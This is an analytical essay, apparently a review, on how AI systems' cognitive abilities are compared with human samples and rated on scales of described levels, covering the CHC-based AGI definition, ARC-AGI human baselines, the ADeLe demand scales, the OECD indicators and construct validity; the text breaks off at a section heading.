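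They also concede that the ten abilities depend on each other. Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and advanced mathematics takes reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. Many of their tasks therefore test abilities in combination, which they think reflects how general intelligence works. But this makes the profile harder to use for diagnosis. A system that can't process video will lose points for that one defect under both visual perception and working memory, which includes answering questions about a long film.

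They write that the weights are one of many reasonable configurations, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. They also say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, not someone with a college degree. Full marks require, among other things, multivariable calculus, competition-level algebra and geometry, and at least average speed on ten separate tests. Many well-educated adults would fall short, so a system could score well below 100% and still match many of the people whose abilities the definition describes.

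## The view that machines must be placed within a measured sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues supplied tasks without a human sample. Many of their pass marks are fixed scores, such as 95% on a set of arithmetic problems, which a grader can apply without testing any people. Burnell and colleagues think a rating requires a comparison with people. In their proposal of March 2026, a system's rating on an ability is the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms on the same tasks, so an evaluator can't rate a system without testing people. The proposal includes a plan for the sample but leaves most of the tasks for later.

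### Ten faculties and the tasks for them

The plan starts from ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites because each draws on several basic faculties. An appendix divides most of the faculties much further. Memory, for instance, includes prospective memory (remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop) and forgetting (dropping information that is wrong or out of date).

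CHC theory comes mostly from correlations among test scores. Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They note, for example, that the ability to learn skills can be separate from the ability to learn facts in people. Because they don't assume that machines are built the same way, they define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of mechanism. They also don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, a division they regard as a feature of human brains.

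The memory faculty includes both knowledge of the world, at which language models excel, and the ability to keep new information. A model like GPT-5, which has broad knowledge but no long-term storage, could therefore get a middling memory score. Unless the evaluator also published scores for the parts, this would hide the model's inability to keep new information, which profiles were supposed to expose.

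Each faculty should have several tasks, and each task should target a particular ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The questions should stay private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because machines still fail some of those, and others should test the limits of human ability. Question formats should also vary, since format alone can raise or lower a score.

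### From task scores to a place among people

The people and the system should work under the same conditions, but sometimes the conditions can't be identical. A person reads with their eyes, while a language model receives text directly as coded chunks, which has no equivalent in human reading. In this case, Burnell and colleagues compare how well each understands the text, and hold that the system should do at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

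To find a system's percentile on a whole faculty, the evaluator needs one overall score for the system and one for each person. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to calculate these scores, and the choice of method can change the percentile. Suppose a system scores one standard deviation above the human average on each of five attention tasks, and so outperforms 84% of people on every one. If people's scores on the tasks correlate at 0.3, the system's average puts it 5/√(5 + 20 × 0.3), or about 1.5, standard deviations above the human mean. It then outperforms about 93% of people, because few people do that well across all five tasks. An evaluator could truthfully report either 84% or 93% as the system's percentile on attention.

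Item response theory is the more sophisticated method that they mention. In its simplest form, the chance that an examinee gets an item right depends only on the gap between the examinee's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

An examinee whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is one unit below has a 27% chance. Once an evaluator has estimated the difficulties, different people can take different items, which makes a long test much cheaper to norm. But the model assumes that items keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and on those tasks a difficulty estimated from people would be wrong for the machine.

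They think a system below the median on any of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real-world work, and one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

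### Three sources of uncertainty

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to estimate the uncertainty of each score, which they say has three main sources. The first is poor task quality, such as a badly worded prompt or a narrow set of tasks. The second is weak construct validity, which occurs when a task draws on the wrong faculty or the model has already seen the answers. The third is randomness in the system's output.

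Evaluators can measure randomness by running the system repeatedly. *Humanity’s First Exam*, which Kelly (2026) presents for Google, is a benchmark of 544 prompts devoted to reliability. But repeated runs don't help with the other two sources. A model that has memorised a leaked test will get the same inflated score every time, and the narrow error bars will make its rating look more trustworthy than it is.

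### The missing tests and the hackathon

Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks don't cover everything this plan requires. They see good ones for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public, which exposes them to contamination.

Google DeepMind therefore asked outsiders to write tests. Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon with Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, which ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants could write tests for executive functions or any of the four neglected faculties. Three entries on executive functions show how close such tests came to comparing AI systems with people.

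One of the two makers of Turn Bench, which won a prize in that track, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farm games, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes midway. In one game Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. The battle games are simplified Pokémon fights in which the player must work out which creature beats which, and in some versions the matchups reverse partway through.

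All five people who tried the battle games found them quite trivial, so a model that fails them has a weakness that these people didn't have. But five testers are too few to form a distribution, and an easy game wouldn't spread people's scores much anyway. If everyone in the sample wins every game, a system that also wins every game only ties with them, so easy tasks can't show how far above the median a system stands. The maker of Turn Bench also concedes that the benchmark has no demonstrated link to performance on real work.

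Another entry tests planning through staff scheduling. A program computes the best possible schedule, and the model earns up to 100 points according to how close it comes. The average score across models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones, the biggest of which have 3,360 slots to fill (*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an average of 84.2. These scores compare models precisely with a mathematical optimum, but they don't measure models against people. Hardly anyone could fill 3,360 slots well by hand, so a model that scores 54 on the large schedules might still be far better than people. In *ExProf-Bench*, gedp (2026) scored 33 models on 150 items based on neuropsychological ideas, and explicitly does not claim that the models' failures are equivalent to human ones.

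The judging drew complaints as well. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, thought an AI had plainly written another of the winning entries. Their suspicion is weak evidence about the benchmark itself, since an AI could write a good test, but it shows why Burnell and colleagues want an independent audit.

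In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a member of Kaggle's staff described open-source results as an intended outcome, so that others could use the work. But Burnell and colleagues warn against published questions, and a test stays useful only if its makers hold some items back or generate new ones. The scheduling test can generate new ones because a program writes each problem. Work on the human comparison has moved more slowly, and nobody appears to have published a profile that compares a real system with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties.

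### Which people define human level

Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. This is practical because recruiters can check a qualification. But the group leaves out everyone who left school early, so on many tasks its median score will be higher than that of all adults.

The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to define. They don't say which qualification is enough, and the first version of their paper described general knowledge as what most members of society know, while a later version changed this to what most *well-educated* people know. A system could pass on general knowledge under the first wording and fail under the second with the same answers.

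*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), an earlier proposal from Google, compares systems with a third group, adults who already have the skill being tested. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English. This is sensible when the question is whether a system could do a job that skilled people do, but it makes two ratings in one profile hard to compare, because the comparison group changes from task to task.

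Experts set the highest standard. They are a suitable comparison group for specialised knowledge, where an ordinary adult's score may be close to guessing. But for most of the ten faculties, such as attention and memory, an evaluator could find unusually able people but no experts.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A system scores 65 on a history quiz and 57 on an attention task, both out of 100. The table gives an invented average for each group, with the standard deviation in brackets. Scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

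| Reference group | History quiz | Share of the group that 65 beats | Attention task | Share of the group that 57 beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 50 (15) | 84% | 50 (10) | 76% |
| University graduates | 60 (12.5) | 66% | 51 (10) | 73% |
| History teachers | 75 (10) | 16% | 51 (10) | 73% |

The system's history score is high compared with those of ordinary adults but low compared with those of history teachers. Its standing on attention barely changes, because years of study improve attention much less than knowledge of history. The choice of group therefore also changes the shape of the profile, so that the system ranks higher in history than in attention among adults in general, but lower among graduates. Someone using the profile to diagnose the system's weaknesses would reach opposite conclusions depending on the group.

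"Human level" therefore has no meaning until the evaluator names a group and a percentile. The group that Burnell and colleagues chose seems the best of the four for judging whether a system matches the abilities people generally have, because it is broad and checkable. It is the wrong group for judging whether a system could replace a specialist.

### How researchers have measured people so far

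Even for a fixed group of people, the human score depends on how researchers calculate it. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concludes from a human study that people with no prior training can solve every task, so the leaderboard lists humans at 100%. But according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the foundation's own data imply that a typical person scores about 53%. Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, puts the average at 60%. Both figures are compatible with the 100% because a task counts as solvable if at least two people solved it. A model that scores 70% could therefore be well below human level or comfortably above it, depending on which figure is used. For the older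 ARC-AGI-1, the listed human score of 98% is the result of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks.

The foundation took more care with its next test, ARC-AGI-3, whose 135 interactive environments work like small games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers tested 458 members of the public in person in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Each person saw an environment once and had one attempt at it, with the same prompt and list of possible actions that AI systems get. The foundation believes this is the largest study of its kind for an AI benchmark.

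Again, at least two people beat each environment, partly because researchers revised or removed environments that proved too hard. Success rates varied across the 25 public environments with published records. All ten players who tried one environment beat it, while only two of 14 beat another. The counts add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, about 42%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize first compared systems with the second-best player on each level. In a random panel of ten, that player is on average around the 82nd percentile of the population, and one lucky early choice could set a mark that later players had almost no chance of reaching. ARC Prize now uses the median player. This is presumably the median of those who finished, since an unfinished level has no final count of actions, and those who finished are a stronger group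 than everyone who tried.

AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. A person slightly better than the median on every level could do the same, so the result doesn't put the model at the 96th percentile of people. ARC Prize itself cautions against treating a perfect score on the test as proof of AGI.

### Objections to measuring people, and the replies

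An obvious objection to testing a sample of people is the cost. If each of ARC Prize's 458 participants came once, the base payment of about $130 adds up to roughly $60,000, before bonuses, staff and premises. With three 20-minute tasks for each faculty, the full plan of Burnell and colleagues would take each participant ten hours, and at the same hourly rate a thousand participants would cost nearly $870,000. Copying a human score from the paper that introduced a dataset is much cheaper, but the evaluator has little idea whether those people were tested under the same conditions as the machine.

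A single evaluation of a leading model can be expensive too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's standard run of Astra cost $26,000, so two or three such runs cost about as much as paying the whole human panel. Evaluators can reuse the human scores for every later model, but they would have to test people again if the questions leaked or if new systems came with tools that the participants never had.

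Sampling error is a more serious problem, and Burnell and colleagues do not include it in their three sources of uncertainty. If a system truly outperforms half the population, its measured percentile against a random panel of ten people will fall between the 30th and the 70th about nine times out of ten. Against a panel of a thousand, it will usually be within three points of the 50th. The 99th percentile is harder to measure. Even with a hundred people, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nobody in the sample beats a system at that level, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it surpasses everyone.

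A larger panel doesn't help if it contains the wrong people. ARC Prize recruited people of various ages, incomes and levels of education, but all of them could get to a testing centre in San Francisco, and the foundation calls the ten or so players for each environment a "small uncontrolled panel". Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample but don't say which country or countries it should represent. For knowledge of history or social customs, the choice of country could matter as much as education does.

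Critics can also doubt whether paid volunteers try hard enough. If they don't, their scores drop and the machine's percentile rises. ARC Prize paid participants $130 plus $5 for each environment they solved, which is a modest incentive. In one environment, four of ten players completed all six levels and two completed none, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether those two found it too hard or lost interest. Turn Bench's maker similarly wondered whether models were making their best effort, and thinks any score reflects both what a model can do and how well the prompt brings it out. An evaluator who tried dozens of prompts on the machine but gave people one set of instructions would favour the machine.

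Cheating with AI distorts the comparison in the other direction. A participant at home can paste the question into a chatbot, and the human baseline then partly measures a machine, perhaps the one under evaluation. Supervised testing in person is the best defence, but it ties a study to one city, whereas online panels reach a representative sample more cheaply. Suppose a system outperforms half of honest participants, but one participant in five cheats with a chatbot that outscores the system. The system then outperforms only 40% of the sample, and an evaluator who trusted the scores would place it below the human median.

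## The view that tasks or systems should be rated on described levels

Burnell and colleagues have to test people on the same questions before they can rate a system. Other researchers avoid this step by describing each level of an ability in advance. A system might then get level 3 on logical reasoning, and a reader can look up what level 3 means. Either an evaluator assigns levels to the test questions and calculates the system's level from its answers, or experts assign the system a level directly.

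### Eighteen scales for test questions

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven measure how much the question demands of general abilities, such as logical reasoning and mind modelling (working out what other people think), and five measure how much knowledge it demands in particular areas. The last two measure features that make a question harder without calling for more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in published material, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need. They also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

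The list comes from a taxonomy that combines human psychology, animal research and AI, and does not follow CHC theory. In the preprint of their paper, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe working memory and processing speed as not very insightful for AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give a fifth of their total points to those two domains.

Each scale has a rubric that defines the ability, describes every level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand) and gives three example questions per level. Zhou and colleagues began with knowledge, and thought of its levels as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They noticed that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer a question at level *l*, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. About one person in a hundred should therefore be able to answer a level 3 question, and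 one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

In the formal version of the rule, a question is at level *l* if at least 95% of random samples of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers it correctly. The printed definition takes the highest such *l*, but only the lowest makes sense, because a larger sample is always more likely to include a solver. By my calculation, a question is at level 3 if between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer it. Zhou and colleagues did not test people to check this, and they leave proper calibration to future work.

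### A language model as the rater

The 16,108 questions come from 20 existing benchmarks, and rating them all on 18 scales takes nearly 290,000 judgments. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so they would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do all the ratings. Zhou and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate the questions, with the rubric and its examples in the prompt.

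To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people on each, and then met to settle the larger disagreements. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and a much smaller Llama model scored 0.74. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ratings hardly changed when they shuffled the answer options.

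All five human raters were co-authors of the paper, so raters new to the rubrics might agree less. Some disagreements were still large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied science 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4, possibly because the people counted the topic as natural science, which has its own scale.

### From the questions' levels to a system's level

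To rate a system's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues first keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. They group these by level and fit an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate at each level. The system's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3, based on 3,785 questions, so it can be expected to fail nearly half of the level 4 questions.

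Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this ability score does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the evaluator copied the 699 questions at level 5 into the test 500 times, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models this way: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four small DeepSeek models trained on the output of a larger one. Larger models mostly scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logic and quantities, as one would expect, but also on mind modelling.

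### One question on several scales

The problem about Janet's pens comes from GSM8K. A typical problem from that dataset has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for inductive reasoning. These levels seem about right for the pens problem, because the solver has to multiply and add small numbers in an obvious order and has no hidden rule to discover. The solver has to give a number rather than choose from a list, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

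One of the small DeepSeek models has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on the same three scales, well above all three demands, so it should succeed. Zhou and colleagues add that its results on GSM8K would hardly change if its quantitative ability fell to 3, but would be much worse if it fell to 1.

The same model got very different scores on four benchmarks whose creators all present them as tests of reasoning:

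| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | What the questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning, typically 2 or below |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Quantitative and logical reasoning mostly around 3, with some at 4 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at 4, with a little at 5 |

The first score alone might suggest that the model can reason, even though the last might suggest that it can't. The demand levels resolve this contradiction, but they explain the order of the scores better than their size. A model with a quantitative ability of 4.5 should have better than even odds on a question that demands level 4, but this one solved about one in eight of the hard problems. This is probably because olympiad problems make several high demands at once, while each ability score comes from a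 separate curve.

### How well the levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on that model's past successes and failures. Its only inputs for a new question were the 18 levels and the guessing figure. They scored each predictor by the probability that it gave a higher forecast to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares these predictors with two simpler kinds. One used a single rating of overall difficulty from GPT-4o, and the other used only atypicality, volume and the guessing figure.

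| Information about the question | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 levels and the guessing figure | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The researchers trained a language model to predict success from the full text of the question. It matched the level-based predictor on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the level-based predictor.

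These are good results, and I find them the best evidence for the approach. But the advantage over a single difficulty rating shrinks to about 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, the case closest to using a model for something new. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience named after the set of rated questions, reports about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That number probably comes from GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct forecasts.

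The predictor also used the question levels and thousands of the model's own results rather than the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues separately tried a simple formula that compares each ability in the profile with the matching demand and averages the results. It scored only 0.76, even though the profiles came from the same questions. Their evidence therefore supports the ratings of questions more strongly than the ratings of systems.

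### The OECD's levels for whole systems

In 2025, after five years of work, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators to give policy makers a way to compare AI with human abilities. Six of the nine indicators concern thinking and communication: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (together with critical thinking) and memory (together with knowledge and learning). The other three are vision, handling objects and robot intelligence. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists a tenth, consciousness.

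Each OECD indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers things that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The levels are therefore ordered by what has been difficult for AI, whereas Zhou and colleagues order theirs by how few people could answer. A skill that nearly everyone has, such as handling unfamiliar objects, could be near the top of an OECD scale and near the bottom of one based on how few people have the skill.

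In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 researchers then reviewed the work. The OECD notes that even AI researchers find it unclear how benchmark results relate to real tasks, and that the advanced levels often lack adequate benchmarks. The ratings therefore depend partly on the experts' judgment, and more so at higher levels.

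A system earns a level only if it has most of the abilities described there "consistently and reliably", which is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. For language, the OECD report places large language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because they have many of the abilities described at level 3 but not all of them reliably enough. *From PISA to AI* gives the same models level 3. The difference is small, but it shows that people can still disagree about which systems meet a written description. On creativity, the top systems were ones like AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, rather than language models.

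In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, the group behind the general scales, criticizes the OECD for having experts assign levels instead of deriving them from experimental results. The experts did consult benchmark results, so the criticism is a little unfair, but nobody can recalculate an OECD rating from a system's answers. The team concedes that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement its own, especially for policy makers. The OECD's approach also covers robots and vision, which the general scales leave out because they apply only to text.

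### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

If questions and systems can be rated on the same scale, perhaps jobs can be too. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, with a new list of 18 abilities chosen for their relevance to everyday work. Three of the researchers had also worked on the general scales.

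They had two models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on the new scales. The models barely agreed on how much the questions demanded attention and inhibitory control, or prospective memory, so the researchers dropped both abilities. Burnell and colleagues want to test these abilities, and the result suggests that rating existing questions won't be enough to do so. The researchers then merged the other 16 abilities into eight groups, because questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others too. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight, and few reached level 4.

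Rating the demands of real work in the same way would have been too laborious, so the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose five important activities, such as analysing data. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability ratings, weighted by these points.

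The score is useful for comparing systems, but an employer can't use it to judge whether a system is good enough. Suppose an activity has 50 points assigned to language, 30 to social understanding and 20 to planning. One system has a strength of 8 on all three, and the other has 16, 16 and 1. With the geometric mean the researchers use, the first scores 8 and the second scores 16^0.8 × 1^0.2, or about 9.2. The second system scores higher, but it will probably fail if the activity needs even moderate planning. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the points measure importance and not the level required, so they recommend using the scores to choose candidates for a pilot.

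They profiled six AI systems and found that scores varied more between abilities than between model families. The employees' answers were also fairly similar across activities, and the same core abilities came up repeatedly. If that holds more widely, an employer might learn more by asking which abilities a job relies on than by comparing suppliers.

### The case for described levels

Few machine learning benchmarks are as pure as the subtests that Flanagan and colleagues ask for, but demand levels let evaluators use questions that test several abilities at once. An evaluator can keep a question that needs both chemistry and logic, record the level of each demand, and take both into account when the system fails. The evaluator can also combine questions from unrelated benchmarks. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to pick smaller sets of questions that are cheaper to run.

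Levels can also keep their meaning when a test becomes too easy. A system that gets every GSM8K problem right has shown it can handle level 2 quantitative reasoning, and evaluators can add harder questions to the same scale without changing the old ratings. Scales derived from a group of AI models are less stable. The ADeLe Team points out that one analysis of language models found three underlying abilities, another found two and a third found one, partly because each used a different group of models.

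The scales may outlast a test, but someone still has to write harder questions. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, answered 84% of the current questions correctly, and very few good questions in the set are at level 5 or above. Ability scores above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and they depend partly on the curves' built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it wrote this version of the paper. Extending the scales will also be difficult because, by the rule of thumb, only one person in a million could answer a level 7 question, so nobody could check its level by testing ordinary samples of people.

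### Are the levels evenly spaced?

Raters can say that one question demands more than another, but they have much more trouble saying how much more. Zhou and colleagues intend level 4 to be twice the demand of level 2, and they want levels to be comparable across abilities. Prunty and colleagues assume that difficulty multiplies by about 2.7 with each level, which makes level 4 more than seven times as difficult as level 2. They also do not treat a 4 on one ability as equivalent to a 4 on another. Both teams use a scale from 0 to 5, and neither has measured the spacing between levels.

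The predictions work, but their success doesn't support any particular spacing between levels. The main predictor consists of decision trees, which use only the order of the levels and would make the same forecasts if level 5 were renamed level 50. It is reasonable to say that a system's logical reasoning improved from 3 to 4. But if it scores 4 on logical reasoning and 3 on social understanding, we can say it is better at logic only if the levels match across scales, which so far is only a design goal.

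### Do raters know what is hard for a machine?

The rubrics describe difficulty from a human point of view, and a machine may struggle with things that people find easy. Agreement between GPT-4o and human raters doesn't show that the ratings fit machines, because both could misjudge a machine in the same way. The levels may not fit people well either. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the examinee has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for mind modelling. By their rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand should get it right, but most five-year-olds do.

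Prunty and colleagues answer a related worry, that a language model is rating questions used to test language models. They argue that the rater only applies a rubric written by human experts. The better reply is that the ratings can be checked against results. If the raters badly misjudged what is hard for machines, machines would not do worse on questions rated at higher levels. Zhou and colleagues ran this check on the questions where each ability was the main demand, and success fell as the level rose on 17 of the 18 scales, all except spatial reasoning. They attribute the exception to having few benchmarks that demand spatial reasoning, which may be right. The curves for mind modelling also rest on only 343 questions, so its levels need more testing before anyone relies on a system's score for it.

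## The view that each rating needs its own evidence of validity

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 four points out of ten for working memory. The score may reflect the model's trouble with sound and images more than its memory, since it lost no points on tasks that use only text. A fourth group of researchers would say that CHC theory was useful for choosing the tasks, but that calling the score "working memory" needs its own evidence.

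The idea goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out construct validity in 1955. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can solve textbook exercises in linear algebra goes only slightly beyond that result. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further, because it also covers common sense, adaptability and metacognition. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* uses the same example to warn policymakers about overgeneralising. Such claims can have legal effects, since the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

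### Kinds of evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. Accuracy on a textbook's exercises is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If an evaluator measures the criterion itself, the main worries are whether the questions cover it and whether the result holds in other settings. A claim about a construct needs more evidence. The table lists the kinds of evidence they distinguish, with an example of each for a working memory rating.

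| Kind of validity | Question | Possible evidence for a working memory rating |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the ability? | The tasks use text, sound and images, and ask the system to rearrange material as well as repeat it |
| Structural | Do the tasks group together as the theory predicts? | Across many systems, scores on the working memory tasks form a cluster |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same ability? | Systems that do well on one team's recall test do well on another team's |
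| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other abilities? | Recall scores correlate less with vocabulary scores than with each other |
| Criterion | Does the score match or predict an outside result? | Systems with higher ratings lose track less often in long assignments |
| External | Does the result hold under other conditions? | Systems keep their order when the evaluator changes the format of the questions |
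| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Developers don't simply train models on recall tests to raise the rating |

### Four roles for one score

An ability score can be a description, a measure, a predictor or an input to a decision. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that evidence for one of these roles does not carry over to the next.

Read as a description, GPT-5's score means only that it earned four points on these tasks. This reading requires accurate grading and a clear account of which tasks the grader used. Evaluators can use CHC theory to avoid filling the whole test with one familiar kind of question, even if machines are nothing like people.

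Saying that GPT-5 has a weak working memory treats its test score as a measure of that ability. The evaluator then needs to show that the tasks cover working memory, that they draw on it and not mainly on something else, and that the scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts.

Suppose a manager uses the rating to predict that GPT-5 will lose track of long assignments. Checking whether the rating predicts this requires testing several systems with different ratings on the same assignments. Testing GPT-5 alone on 400 assignments isn't enough, because its rating is the same for all 400 and so can't explain why it fails some and completes others. If the manager then uses the rating to reject GPT-5 for the job, the manager also has to compare the costs and errors of the alternatives, including using no AI.

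Even good evidence for two neighbouring steps may not connect them. In an invented example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the evaluator supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. These figures don't show that the reviewed drafts are reliable. If the product misses a controlling case on one request in five, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final documents contain a serious error, even if both figures are true.

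Reynolds describes a similar real case, in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

A law firm could avoid the problem by testing the product on its own requests and having its own lawyers review the drafts. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test replaces the inference from the benchmark rather than confirming it. An ability rating may then add little to that decision. The rating is more useful for choosing which systems to try, or for work that nobody can test in advance.

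### Whether machine scores correlate as human scores do

The labels in CHC theory come largely from correlations between people's scores, although psychologists still dispute how many separate abilities those correlations support. One check is whether the scores of AI systems follow the same pattern. Reynolds reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, but could not interpret the four narrower factors beneath it. This result gives little help to someone who wants to rate abilities separately.

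In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tracked the correlations over time. Krakauer calculated the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences.

Krakauer used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then, models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Reynolds cites this drop as a sign that the structure is not a fixed property of AI systems.

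The 64% is weak evidence because four models are too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks, and Krakauer treats the result as descriptive. When Krakauer pooled all the models, the share stayed above 90%. In a better comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. The reasoning models can't explain that fall, because the later period ended as they arrived. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise, for example in coding.

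Both a high share and a falling one make ability ratings difficult to justify. If one component accounts for 92% of the differences, the benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, so giving each benchmark a separate ability label adds little. If the share is falling, the benchmarks are becoming more distinct, but a label that researchers justified with models from 2023 may not fit later models.

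The groupings also differ from those in CHC theory. After Krakauer removed the first component, school arithmetic grouped with coding, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions. A psychologist would probably have put both kinds of mathematics together under quantitative knowledge. This result comes from only 19 models, so it could easily change. Krakauer also found many negative correlations at this stage and took them to mean that models trade one skill for another. That is doubtful, because negative correlations would appear even without a trade-off. All five benchmarks count about equally in the component, so once it is removed, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero.

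### When tests agree with each other but not with behaviour

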